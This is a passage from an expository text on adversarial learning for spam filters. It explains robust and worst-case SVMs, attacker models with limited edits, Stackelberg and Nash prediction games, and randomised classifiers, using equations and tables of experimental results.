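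In *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024) use a related loss, max(0, 2 − y·score/ζ), where ζ bounds how far the attacker can change the score. They train linear classifiers with linear programming, without needing to generate attacked examples. They also prove that the number of training examples needed for a given accuracy is of the same order as without an attacker.

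### Attackers who can make only certain edits

The theorem of the prediction game assumed that the attacker could make fractional changes, such as removing 0.3 of a word. The worst-case problem doesn't need this assumption, because the maximum of convex functions is convex whatever the set Zᵢ is, even if it is a list of real emails.

In *Convex Learning with Invariances*, Teo, Globerson and colleagues built their SVM for invariances on this fact. The learner lists transformations that shouldn't change a message's class, such as replacing "Viagra" with "V1agra", and trains on the worst one for each message. Brückner and Scheffer show that their worst-case game with the hinge loss is a special case of this SVM.

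The list of possible edits can be far too long to write out, so Teo and colleagues build it up as they train:

1. Start with an empty list of altered versions for each message.
2. For each message, find the permitted edit that does the most damage to the current classifier.
3. If this edit gives a loss noticeably higher than anything on the message's list, add it and retrain on the lists.
4. Stop when a full pass through the messages adds nothing.

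The method only requires a fast way to do step 2. For spam, Teo and colleagues let the attacker multiply the counts of up to K words by factors in a fixed range, such as 0.5 to 1.5. With a linear filter, the learner can calculate how much each word's best rescaling would lower the score, sort the words, and take the top K. This is fast even with the 206,908 features in their spam data. But real spammers routinely add new words, and this attacker can only change the counts of words already in the message, because multiplying a count of zero gives zero.

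Teo and colleagues also tested the method on handwritten digits, using 20 transformations, such as small shifts and rotations, and only 10 to 50 training images per digit. The method was clearly more accurate than an ordinary SVM. Adding every transformed image to the training data in advance also helped, but the resulting classifier had about twice as many support vectors.

### When robustness is the same as regularisation

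An ordinary SVM already penalises the size of its weight vector w, and the robust hinge loss adds another penalty on that size. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that the two penalties are the same for one kind of attacker.

Their attacker has a single budget B for the whole training set. In the simplest case the changes δᵢ must satisfy Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ B. If no boundary separates the training data, then for every w and b

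the maximum of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b)) over all permitted δ = B‖w‖∗ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

The left side is a worst-case loss with no regularisation, and the right side is an ordinary hinge loss with a norm penalty. If the attacker uses a share αᵢ of the budget on message i, that message's loss rises by at most αᵢB‖w‖∗. The shares add up to 1, so the total loss rises by at most B‖w‖∗. The attacker can reach this bound by using the whole budget on one message whose hinge loss is already positive. Such a message always exists because the data aren't separable, so every boundary misclassifies at least one message.

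The general theorem starts from a base set of possible changes to a single example. The base set must contain "no change", be bounded, and extend equally far in opposite directions. The full uncertainty set must include every case in which one example changes by an element of the base set and the others stay the same. It may also include cases in which the examples share the budget, so that example i changes by αᵢ times an element of the base set and the αᵢ add up to 1, but it may include nothing else. The robust hinge loss falls outside the theorem because it gives every example a full budget. The total change across n examples can then reach nε, and Xu and colleagues call such sets overly conservative.

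The usual SVM penalty is ½‖w‖² rather than B‖w‖, but the two problems have the same solutions once we adjust the constants. Comparing their derivatives gives B = ‖w‖/C, where w is the ordinary SVM's solution. If C = 1 and ‖w‖ = 2, for example, the ordinary SVM is robust to a total change of 2. Its margin is 0.5, so a total change of 2 could move four messages by the width of the margin, or 400 messages by 0.005 each. This robustness may be adequate against scattered noise, but it offers little protection when every spam sender rewrites every message.

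The theorem also holds for kernels if the attacker's changes are made in the kernel's feature space. Many points in that space correspond to no real email, but including them only makes the worst-case guarantee more conservative, provided that the permitted set also covers the real edits. With the Gaussian kernel, moving an input by a distance d moves it by at most d/σ in feature space, so protection there carries over to the inputs. However, the theorem requires data that can't be separated, and a Gaussian kernel can separate any training set of distinct points. When the data can be separated, the regularised objective is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

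### Euclidean attacks on separable data

When a boundary does separate the data, a Euclidean limit for each example changes nothing at all, as long as it is smaller than the margin. The hard-margin SVM allows no slack, and its robust version is

minimise ½‖w‖² over w and b

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − ε‖w‖ ≥ 1 for every i.

If a boundary separates the classes and its distance from the nearest training example is r, the smallest value of yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is r‖w‖, so the constraints reduce to ‖w‖(r − ε) ≥ 1. They can hold only if r is larger than ε, and the shortest permitted w then has length 1/(r − ε). In the ordinary SVM, the shortest permitted w has length 1/r. Both lengths are smallest when r is as large as possible, so the two machines choose the same boundary.

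The only difference is the scale of the scores. If the widest margin is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, the ordinary SVM has ‖w‖ = 2 and the robust one has ‖w‖ = 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33, but both classify every message the same way. The robust SVM adds no protection because the ordinary SVM already keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. If ε is at least as large as the widest margin, the robust problem has no solution.

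The soft-margin version gains little more from robustness. Dividing w and b by 1 + ε‖w‖ gives w′ and b′. The robust objective then depends only on ‖w′‖ and the ordinary hinge loss of w′ and b′, and it increases with both. The solution must therefore have the lowest hinge loss possible for its value of ‖w′‖, as does the solution of an ordinary SVM with some other value of C. Unless ε is so large that the best w is zero, a learner who tunes C can find the same boundary without modelling an attacker.

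If the attacker can move only spam, replacing b with b + ε‖w‖/2 turns the problem into the two-sided problem with half the ε. The boundary keeps its direction and shifts by ε/2 towards the legitimate mail, so, as with uneven margins, the learner could get the same effect by moving the threshold.

### When every feature can change a little

A Euclidean attacker reduces the margin of every boundary by ε, but the reduction from an ℓ∞ attacker depends on the boundary's direction. It equals ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖, which is small if w puts its weight on a few features and large if it spreads its weight over many. The robust SVM can therefore have a narrower margin than the standard SVM before the attack, but it loses less of that margin to the attack.

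Suppose the only training example is a spam message with a value of 2 on one feature and 0.1 on each of 100 others, and the classifier has no bias term b. The ordinary hard-margin SVM has w = x/5, which gives the message a score of 1. If ε = 0.5, the attacker can lower this score by 0.5 × 12/5 = 1.2, to −0.2, and the message gets through. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives a formula for the robust solution in this case. Each weight is proportional to max(0, |xⱼ| − ε), with the sign of xⱼ. The 100 small features get no weight, since the attacker can reverse their signs. The robust w is 2/3 on the large feature, and the attack lowers the score from 4/3 to exactly 1.

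If the attacker can delete a few features, however large their values, the learner should do the opposite and spread the weight across many features, because this attacker does the most damage when one feature carries most of the weight.

With more examples, and still without b, the ℓ∞-robust SVM is

minimise ½‖w‖² over w

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖₁ ≥ 1 for every i.

The robust SVM has its own version of support vectors. The attacker's worst-case move takes each training example xᵢ to zᵢ = xᵢ − yᵢεs, where sⱼ is the sign of wⱼ, or a suitable number between −1 and 1 if wⱼ is zero. Feng and Paudice call xᵢ an *adversarial support vector* if zᵢ lies exactly on the margin. The solution w is a weighted sum of these zᵢ, just as the ordinary SVM's w is a weighted sum of its support vectors. For any fixed w, the attack lowers every example's margin by the same amount, so the nearest examples stay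 the nearest, and the two machines can have different support vectors only because their weights differ.

Feng and Paudice then prove that adversarial training with the logistic loss, instead of the hinge loss, leads to the same boundary as the robust SVM. They assume that some boundary still separates the classes after the worst ℓ∞ attack, and they train by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves w a small way down the slope of the loss. The direction of w converges to the robust SVM's direction for any constant step size. An earlier proof by Li and colleagues needed step sizes that shrink exponentially as the number of features grows.

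Convergence is very slow, though. The gap between the two directions shrinks in proportion to ln(ln t)/ln t, where t is the number of steps, and Feng and Paudice give a dataset on which it shrinks no faster. This ratio is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. Feng and Paudice also show that for any number of steps there is a dataset on which the loss is still above a fixed constant after that many steps, whatever the step size. When the number of features is manageable, solving the quadratic program directly avoids both problems.

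### Limits based on the data

A single ε sets the same limit for every feature, although some features are much easier to change than others. In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) derive each feature's limit from the data instead. They let the attacker alter only spam, and they train with the hinge loss.

Their *free-range* attacker knows only the smallest and largest values that each feature normally takes, minⱼ and maxⱼ. The attacker can move feature j of message i by any amount between C_f(minⱼ − xᵢⱼ) and C_f(maxⱼ − xᵢⱼ). The constant C_f is 0 for no attack and 1 for complete freedom within the range. The worst attack lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative one, as far as the limits allow. If u holds the positive parts of the weights and v the negative parts, the training problem is

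minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ over w, b, ξ, t, u and v

subject to

ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + tᵢ for every i,

tᵢ ≥ C_f Σⱼ [uⱼ(xᵢⱼ − minⱼ) + vⱼ(maxⱼ − xᵢⱼ)] for spam, and tᵢ = 0 for legitimate mail,

w = u − v, with u and v nonnegative.

Here tᵢ is the amount by which the attacker can lower the score of message i. All the constraints are linear, so this is another convex quadratic program.

The *restrained* attacker moves each spam message towards a target gᵢ, such as the average legitimate message, but can't go all the way without spoiling the message's purpose. For each feature, the attacker can cover at most a share

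qᵢⱼ = C_ξ(1 − C_δ |gᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ| / (|gᵢⱼ| + |xᵢⱼ|))

of the distance to the target. Both constants lie between 0 and 1. A larger C_ξ or a smaller C_δ means a stronger attack. For example, if a feature is 0.8 in the spam and 0.2 in the target, and both constants are 1, the attacker can cover 40% of the gap. If the target value is 0, the share is C_ξ(1 − C_δ), which is zero when C_δ = 1. At that setting a sender can't even tone down a word that legitimate mail never contains, although that is the first thing a real sender would try.

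The objective and the constraints on ξᵢ are the same as before. For spam, the limit on tᵢ becomes

tᵢ ≥ Σⱼ qᵢⱼpᵢⱼ, with pᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and pᵢⱼ ≥ wⱼ(xᵢⱼ − gᵢⱼ).

The attacker changes a feature only if moving it towards the target lowers the score, so pᵢⱼ can't be negative. This problem is also convex, but it has an extra unknown for every feature of every spam message. With 200 spam messages and the half-million features of the email collection mentioned earlier, it would have over 100 million unknowns.

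### How the assumed attack affects accuracy

Zhou and colleagues compared these machines with an ordinary SVM and a one-class SVM. They attacked the test data by moving each spam message a fraction f of the way towards a randomly chosen legitimate one. They deliberately chose an attack that matches neither of their models. It doesn't use the classifier's weights, so it isn't a Stackelberg follower's best response, and a sender who had studied the filter could do more damage.

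Their first dataset was two well-separated clouds of artificial points. At f = 0.7, the ordinary SVM's accuracy fell to 50.2%, no better than guessing, while the free-range machine with C_f = 0.5 scored 93.0%. The free-range machine scored only 51.2% with C_f = 0.1, which assumed too weak an attack. Setting C_f = 0.9 assumed too strong an attack, and accuracy was 50.0% even when there was no attack.

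This last result follows from the constraints. At C_f = 1, the attacker can move every spam message to the lowest-scoring point in the permitted range. No legitimate message within the range can score lower, so no choice of weights separates the classes. The training loss is then lowest with w = 0, so the filter assigns every message the same label.

Zhou and colleagues also used two real datasets. Spambase contains 4,601 emails with 57 features, and they trained on about 230 emails at a time. The web spam collection contains 350,000 pages with 254 features, and they trained on 3,500 pages. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over ten runs. The ordinary SVM's figures come from the same experiments as the restrained machine's.

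| Data and machine | No attack | f = 0.3 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase: ordinary SVM | 88.4 | 81.2 | 76.1 | 68.6 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.9 (weak) | 87.4 | 82.1 | 76.6 | 72.0 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.5 | 87.4 | 86.0 | 84.9 | 80.4 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.1 (strong) | 83.6 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 81.5 |
| Web spam: ordinary SVM | 87.1 | 76.9 | 65.9 | 51.2 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.1 (weak) | 87.3 | 82.2 | 69.9 | 55.2 |
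| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.5 | 85.5 | 83.3 | 77.2 | 64.1 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.9 (strong) | 82.2 | 80.3 | 74.9 | 67.1 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.1 (weak) | 81.4 | 79.0 | 72.7 | 59.1 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.9 (strong) | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |

On Spambase, the restrained SVM with C_δ = 0.5 lost one point of accuracy when there was no attack and gained almost 12 at f = 0.7. On web spam, the strong free-range SVM scored 60.6% at every attack level, which is consistent with giving every page the same answer. The one-class SVM did worse than the ordinary SVM at every attack level in the table on both datasets.

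On web spam with no attack, the restrained machine loses 1.6 points of accuracy at C_ξ = 0.5 and 4.9 at 0.9, so protection against strong attacks does reduce accuracy here. Zhou and colleagues write that the machine loses nothing in this case. This is true at C_ξ = 0.1, but they recommend values of at least 0.5. On a second artificial dataset, with overlapping classes, the restrained machine beat the ordinary SVM by less than one point at every level of attack.

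To set the constants, they suggest starting with the attacks that experts in the field expect, then assuming stronger ones until accuracy begins to fall. A learner can also give each feature its own constant, so that features senders can't change stay fixed.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Brückner and Scheffer objected to zero-sum models because a spam sender wants to make money, not to maximise the provider's losses. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) repeats this objection and adds that even a general-sum Stackelberg game may be too pessimistic, because it assumes the follower knows the classifier exactly. Similarly, Xu and colleagues point out that when the disturbances are neutral noise, an ordinary regularised classifier often does better than one trained to withstand the worst change to every example at once.

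Brückner and Scheffer's own experiments support the objection. They trained filters on old mail from four collections, tested them on 20 successive portions of the later mail in each, and counted the statistically significant differences in F1. The worst-case version of their game beat the ordinary SVM 50 times and lost 8 times. Against the version with a logistic attacker, it won 9 times and lost 48. Modelling a hostile attacker was better than ignoring the attacker, but modelling one with a plausible motive was better still. (Both versions used the logistic loss for the learner.)

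In the same tests, however, the SVM for invariances with rescaled word counts beat the ordinary SVM 64 times and lost twice. It beat the worst-case version of the game 39 to 10 and lost to the logistic attacker's version 30 to 18. The SVM for invariances and the worst-case game both assume a hostile attacker, but they differ in what that attacker can do and in the learner's loss. Much of the pessimism therefore seems to come from the changes the attacker is allowed to make. Zhou and colleagues' results support this. Their free-range and restrained attackers both maximise the learner's loss, but only the SVM trained against the free-range attacker gave the same answer for every example of web spam data.

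The best reply to the objection is that the learner doesn't have to know what the attacker wants. For a given classifier, no attack within the permitted set can push the loss on the training messages above the worst-case value, whatever the attacker's motive. A filter trained against a profit-seeking sender has no such guarantee if the sender wants something else. The worst-case learner still has to guess how much senders can change their messages, and the guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the permitted set. Cross-validation on old mail is as poor a guide here as it was for ρ, and it tends to favour assuming a weak attacker. A provider with good evidence about what senders earn and what their changes cost should use it to model their motives. Without that evidence, a worst-case SVM with a narrow, realistic set of edits is the safer choice.

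## Simultaneous moves and randomised classifiers

In every game so far, the attacker has seen the classifier before acting. But providers keep their filters secret, and senders may have to write their next campaign without knowing the new filter. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) models this as a game with simultaneous moves, in which each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. The players have the same kinds of costs as in the Stackelberg prediction game.

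### What the learner gives up

The usual solution of such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. As in the Stackelberg game, the attacker's moved messages z are a best response to the weights w. But the learner takes the moved messages as fixed and trains an ordinary SVM on them, whereas a Stackelberg leader also takes into account that smaller weights make the attacker move less.

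A learner who ignores that fact can end up with a higher loss. Take the earlier example with a legitimate message at −1 and a spam message that the attacker moves from 1 to 1 − 1.25w. While the moved spam lies to the right of −1, a learner who takes its position as given can cut the hinge loss to zero with a large enough weight. But a larger weight makes the spam move further. The two choices are best responses to each other only at w = 1.6, where the spam lands on the legitimate message and no filter can tell them apart. The total hinge loss is then 2, compared with 1.2 for a learner who commits first.

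Regularisation prevents this collapse. If the learner minimises the average hinge loss plus (λ/2)w², with λ = 1.5, the equilibrium weight is about 0.47 and the spam stops at about 0.41, well short of the legitimate message.

### When there is exactly one equilibrium

Some games have no Nash equilibrium. In the earlier game with costs 7α + β² and 3(β − α)², the first player would lower α without limit whatever β was. Other games have several, and then the learner may prepare for one while the attacker plays another. Brückner and colleagues point out that such a mismatch can be arbitrarily costly for both players, so they look for conditions that guarantee exactly one equilibrium. (They also withdraw their own 2009 theorem on the subject, because Kanzow found a flaw in its proof.)

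At least one equilibrium exists if

- both losses are convex in the score and have two continuous derivatives,
- both penalties, on the length of w and on changes to the data, are strongly convex and equally smooth, and
- each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set.

Features that can only be 0 or 1 violate the last condition, so Brückner and colleagues again allow fractional changes. They expect the resulting filter to be more defensive than necessary but less defensive than a worst-case filter.

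For the equilibrium to be unique, the two losses must also have the same second derivative at every score, and the penalties must be strong enough. (A third, technical condition always holds when the transformation cost is the average squared distance.) The case of one message with one feature shows where these requirements come from. The learner's cost has slope zℓ′ + λw in w, and the attacker's has slope wm′ + ρ(z − x) in z. By a theorem that Rosen proved in 1965, the equilibrium is unique if the matrix of derivatives of these slopes,

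| | Change in w | Change in z |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's slope | λ + z²ℓ″ | ℓ′ + wzℓ″ |
| Attacker's slope | m′ + wzm″ | ρ + w²m″ |

is positive definite. This means that for any changes p in w and q in z, not both zero, the sum of the four entries weighted by p², pq, pq and q² is positive. If ℓ″ and m″ are equal, the terms that contain them add up to ℓ″(zp + wq)², which is never negative. What remains is

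λp² + (ℓ′ + m′)pq + ρq²,

which is positive if 4λρ > (ℓ′ + m′)². With the losses used here, neither slope exceeds 1 in size, so λρ > 1 is enough.

For n messages the condition is λρ > n Σᵢ cᵢaᵢ, where cᵢ and aᵢ are the weights that the two players give to message i. With equal weights this is again λρ > 1. The easier it is for senders to change their mail, the more strongly the learner has to regularise. Brückner and colleagues find this reasonable, since old mail is then a poor guide to new mail and the filter shouldn't fit the old mail closely.

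### Smoothing the hinge loss

Because the hinge loss has a corner, the Nash SVM replaces it with the trigonometric loss mentioned earlier. With u = y·score and a smoothing width s, the loss is

- −u if u < −s,
- (s − u)/2 − (s/π) cos(πu/2s) if u is between −s and s,
- 0 if u > s.

The middle piece joins the two straight lines with matching slopes and curvatures. The attacker's loss is the same function, with every message treated as if its label were −1, so all senders want low scores.

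The equal-curvature condition explains why the bend is at a score of 0 and not at 1, where the hinge loss has its corner. A hinge smoothed around 1 would curve near a score of +1 for spam and near −1 for legitimate mail. The attacker's loss doesn't depend on the label, so its curvature couldn't match both.

### Why taking turns may never settle

The obvious way to look for an equilibrium is to have the attacker respond to the current filter, retrain the learner on the attacked mail, and repeat until nothing changes. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that this process can go on for ever, even when the classifier is linear. In their zero-sum game, the learner minimises the regularised hinge loss and the attacker can change every feature by up to ε.

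They assume that the features are independent within each class, and that feature j averages μⱼ for spam and −μⱼ for legitimate mail. They call a feature *non-robust* if |μⱼ| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then push its average to zero or beyond. Suppose μⱼ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02:

1. The learner gives the feature a positive weight, because it is slightly higher in spam.
2. The attacker lowers it by 0.02 in spam and raises it by 0.02 in legitimate mail, so the averages become −0.01 and 0.01.
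3. The learner retrains. A positive weight would now increase the penalty on w without reducing the expected hinge loss, so the new weight is negative or zero.
4. If it is negative, the attacker reverses direction. The averages become 0.03 and −0.03, and the learner's next weight is positive or zero.

With enough non-robust features and strong enough regularisation, the weights never converge. The game still has an equilibrium, and the classifier is the same in every equilibrium. Balcan and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the attacker shifts each non-robust feature only until its average is zero, which is less than the budget allows. The learner then gives the feature no weight, so the attacker has no reason to shift it further.

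The learner can also reach a robust classifier by minimising the robust hinge loss of the previous section, which already includes the attacker's best response. Balcan and colleagues compared this method with taking turns on artificial data with one feature that matched the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak features like the one above. The classifier trained by taking turns got every unattacked example right and none of the examples that the attacker could change. The one trained on the robust loss scored 70% on both, since it relied on the one feature that the attacker couldn't reverse.

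A similar gap appeared on images of handwritten zeros and ones. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 80% with the robust loss and about 20% with taking turns. Taking turns did worse as the learner came closer to a full best response in each round. When the learner took only one small training step per round, the two methods did about equally well. With two steps per round, accuracy from taking turns fell by about 10 points, and with three by almost 20.

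A provider who retrains on each new wave of spam takes turns in much the same way. The theorem doesn't apply directly to email, because words aren't independent and neither side finds its exact best response. But it does show that repeated retraining isn't guaranteed to eventually produce a stable filter.

### How to find the equilibrium

Brückner and colleagues avoid full best responses in two ways. The first method calculates both players' best responses to the current pair of choices, then moves both players only part of the way towards them. The step size is chosen to lower the total amount by which the players could still reduce their losses by switching. That total is zero only at an equilibrium.

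The second is the extragradient method, which doesn't require best responses:

1. From the current choices, each player looks a short way down the slope of their own cost.
2. The method calculates both slopes again at this trial point.
3. Both players return to where they started and take their actual step using the new slopes.
4. They repeat this until the steps become negligible.

Plain gradient steps can circle an equilibrium because each player's step changes the gradient the other was following. Looking ahead before each step corrects for this.

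Both methods converge to the unique equilibrium when the conditions hold. In trials with random starting points, they still gave the same result when λρ was up to four times smaller than the conditions require. When it was 8 or 16 times smaller, some runs failed to converge or moved towards different equilibria. Both methods are slow. The first took up to 150 times as long as training without an attacker, and the second often needed several thousand steps.

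### The spam study

Brückner and colleagues tested the Nash SVM on four email collections of 75,000 to 170,000 messages each. They trained on samples of 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest mail.

In the first test, they attacked the mail with the equilibrium response. The table gives the average F1 over 100 repetitions.

| Collection | Ordinary SVM, no attack | Ordinary SVM, attacked | Nash SVM, no attack | Nash SVM, attacked |
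|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.955 | 0.928 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.961 | 0.985 | 0.976 |
| Authors' own mail | 0.961 | 0.932 | 0.957 | 0.936 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.979 | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.968 |

The Nash SVM did better under attack on all four collections, but by less than half a point on the authors' own mail. The test favoured the Nash SVM because it used the attack that SVM was designed for. But the attacker wasn't responding to the ordinary SVM's weights, and a sender who knew them could have done more damage to the ordinary SVM.

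The second test used real mail from later periods, so the senders' behaviour didn't come from the model. By the counting method used in Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 tests, the Nash SVM beat the ordinary SVM in 65 of 80 comparisons and lost in two. It beat Nash logistic regression, which uses logistic loss in the same game, by 30 wins to 22.

The smoother loss doesn't explain the improvement, because an SVM with the trigonometric loss but no attacker lost to the ordinary SVM 53 times and never won. The Nash SVM also won 57 to 3 against a worst-case SVM for invariances, whose attacker could delete up to 25 words from each spam message. That worst-case SVM did worse than the ordinary SVM, with 20 wins and 30 losses, although the version with rescaled word counts had easily beaten the ordinary SVM in the 2011 tests.

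The advantage was small on the TREC 2007 collection, which covers only about three months, and it shrank on the provider's mail as the training sample grew. The study also confirms that ρ is hard to choose. Brückner and colleagues tried to tune it on the mail that immediately followed the training period, but ρ hardly affected F1 there, even though it did affect F1 on the later test mail. They chose ρ = 2 for the Nash SVM because it generally did best across many values of λ.

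### Does probing undermine the Nash strategy?

Playing the equilibrium strategy makes sense only under certain conditions. The attacker must be rational, in the sense of minimising the cost that the model assigns to it. There must be only one equilibrium. And the attacker must act without knowing the classifier. (Both players must also know each other's costs, as in the Stackelberg game.)

The argument for a Stackelberg model is that real attackers violate the last condition. A spam sender can open an account with the provider, send test messages and see which ones reach the inbox. Brückner and colleagues accept that a Stackelberg game is the better model when the attacker can learn about the filter before acting. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) likewise treats anyone who can query a model as a follower.

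The counter-argument is that it is too pessimistic to assume the attacker fully knows the classifier. Test messages reveal only whether certain emails get through, and Brückner and colleagues point out that neither email providers nor card companies publish details of their defences. Fenaux and colleagues add that limiting the number of queries can largely stop attackers from probing a model. Such limits are harder to enforce in email, where a sender can open many test accounts.

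Within the model, the attacker's equilibrium move is already a best response to the equilibrium filter, so an attacker who discovers the weights by probing has no reason to change moves. But the learner might do better by committing to a filter first. When the attacker has a single best response to every filter, a learner who moves first can commit to the equilibrium weights and get the equilibrium result, so the best commitment is at least as good. In the two-message example, committing first reduced the loss from 2 to 1.2.

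This reassurance depends on the model using the right costs for the attacker. If senders can make changes that are too costly in the model, knowing the weights helps them find those changes. Since providers can't rule out probing, the Stackelberg order of moves seems the safer default for spam. The Nash game fits better when an attacker gets few attempts and little feedback.

### Drawing the classifier at random

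A learner can also make its classifier harder to predict by choosing it at random. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* extends the Nash game by letting both players randomise. The learner chooses a probability distribution over filters, the attacker chooses one over changes to the mail, and each minimises its own expected cost. Spam senders already randomise to some extent, for instance by adding random dictionary words.

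In the SVM version, the learner chooses a mean and standard deviation for each weight and for the constant b, then draws each value from the corresponding normal distribution. The attacker does the same for every feature of every message. The learner keeps the hinge loss. The attacker's loss is max(0, 1 + y·score), the hinge loss with the label reversed, plus a penalty on the squared distance the messages move.

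Averaging over the random draws smooths the corner of the hinge loss. The quantity 1 − y·score is a sum of many random products, so when there are many features it is approximately normal, with some mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected hinge loss is then

μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. At the corner, where μ = 0, an ordinary SVM has a loss of 0, while a randomised one with σ = 0.5 has an expected loss of about 0.2. The formula has derivatives of every order when σ is positive, so the learner can use the extragradient method without substituting another loss.

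An equilibrium always exists in this game, but it may not be unique, because the learner's objective does not penalise b. Adding a small penalty on b, together with strong enough regularisation elsewhere, would guarantee uniqueness. The paper argues against this because stronger regularisation restricts either the filter or the simulated attacker. Either restriction may make the boundary fit less tightly around the legitimate mail, which leaves more room for evasion.

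The experiments compared linear classifiers on handwritten digits, TREC 2007 email and PDF files, some of which contained malware. The simulated attacker knew the classifier and made the most damaging changes within a limit. For PDFs it could only add keywords, because removing them might break the malicious code. The experiments measured the share of attacks each classifier detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate examples.

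With no attack, all the methods performed about equally well on digits and email, but the randomised SVM and the SVM for invariances detected slightly less malware in PDFs. Under attack, these two methods were clearly more robust on email and PDFs, while the Nash SVM did no better there than the ordinary SVM. On digits, the randomised SVM matched the Nash SVM at telling 1 from 3 and the SVM for invariances at telling 6 from 7.

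The Nash SVM's results on email support the concern about probing. It did well on later mail from real senders, but lost its advantage against an attacker who knew the weights and tailored its changes to them.

It is less clear whether randomness made the other classifier robust. On email, the randomised SVM spread its weight more evenly over the words, so an attacker had to change more of them. The SVM for invariances did the same without randomness. The experiments also kept the variance of the learner's weights at or below 0.001, so filters drawn from the same distribution differed little. The paper leaves the role of randomness open.

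### What disclosure costs

Fenaux and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from learning whether a network is defended, meaning built to resist small changes to its inputs. Their experiments used neural networks that classify images, not SVMs. The defender uses either an ordinary network or a defended one. The attacker can't query this network, and instead prepares altered images that fool a stand-in network, hoping they will also fool the target. The stand-in can also be ordinary or defended, and attacks usually work better when it is of the same type as the target.

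They ran nine attacks against 163 target networks on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For one attack on ImageNet, the target networks misclassified these percentages of the altered images:

| | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Stand-in defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender openly chooses a defended network, the attacker uses a defended stand-in and the error rate is 36.41%. If the choice is secret, the defender does best to use the undefended network about 21.5% of the time. The attacker then can't be sure of matching the defender's network, and the error rate falls by 0.34 percentage points to 36.07%.

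Across the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, disclosure helped the attacker in 11, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the gain was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. The effects are small, but the attacker learns only whether the network is defended, not its weights or the type of defence.

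How much the defender loses by moving first also depends on what it discloses. Fenaux and colleagues require an open defender to commit to one type of network. Their game is zero-sum with finitely many choices, so by von Neumann's theorem a defender who may commit to probabilities does just as well by moving first. The defender in the example could announce the 21.5% policy and lose nothing, as long as the attacker didn't learn which network was in use.

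## When the attacker has several equally good replies

Several replies may be equally good for the attacker but harm the learner to different degrees. The learner then has to make an assumption about how the attacker will choose among them.

### Optimistic and pessimistic learners

Suppose an email provider is choosing between two filters, and a spam sender can target either abandoned accounts or accounts in use. The sender's client pays for every delivered message, whether or not anyone reads it.

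| | Sender's cost | Provider's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A, abandoned accounts | 2 | 1 |
| Filter A, accounts in use | 2 | 5 |
| Filter B, abandoned accounts | 2 | 3 |
| Filter B, accounts in use | 3 | 6 |

Against filter A, the sender is indifferent between replies that give the learner a loss of 1 and a loss of 5. An *optimistic* learner assumes that the sender breaks ties in the learner's favour, so it expects a loss of 1 from filter A and chooses it. A *pessimistic* learner expects a loss of 5 from filter A and chooses B, where the sender's only best reply gives a loss of 3. A worst-case learner would choose A, because the largest possible loss is 5 under A and 6 under B, even though the sender has no reason to cause the loss of 6.

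With F for the learner's cost, f for the attacker's and R(w) for the attacker's best replies as before, the two versions of the bi-level problem are

optimistic: minimise, over w, the minimum of F(w, z) over all z in R(w);

pessimistic: minimise, over w, the maximum of F(w, z) over all z in R(w).

The optimistic version is easier to solve. As Salas explains, the learner in effect also chooses the reply from among the attacker's best. The pessimistic version adds a maximisation between the two levels, effectively making it a three-level problem, according to *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025). It also needs stronger assumptions to guarantee that a solution exists.

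In the earlier example, the leader minimises |x| + y, and the follower's reply y jumps from 0 to 1 as x passes 0. The follower is indifferent at x = 0, so an optimistic leader picks that point and expects a loss of 0, while a pessimistic leader expects a loss of 1 there. The pessimistic leader can choose x = −0.01 for a loss of 0.01, and −0.001 is better still, but no choice is best, so the problem has no pessimistic solution. In practice, this leader can break the tie by choosing x slightly below 0, which adds almost nothing to its loss. The provider with two filters cannot do this, so its assumption about ties changes its decision.

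In Brückner and Scheffer's prediction game, the quadratic transformation cost rules out ties by leaving the attacker exactly one best reply.

### An attacker who writes new messages

In the 2024 model of Benfield and colleagues, the attacker generates new messages and there is no transformation cost. Each feature records whether a word is present (1) or absent (0), and the attacker chooses how often each word appears.

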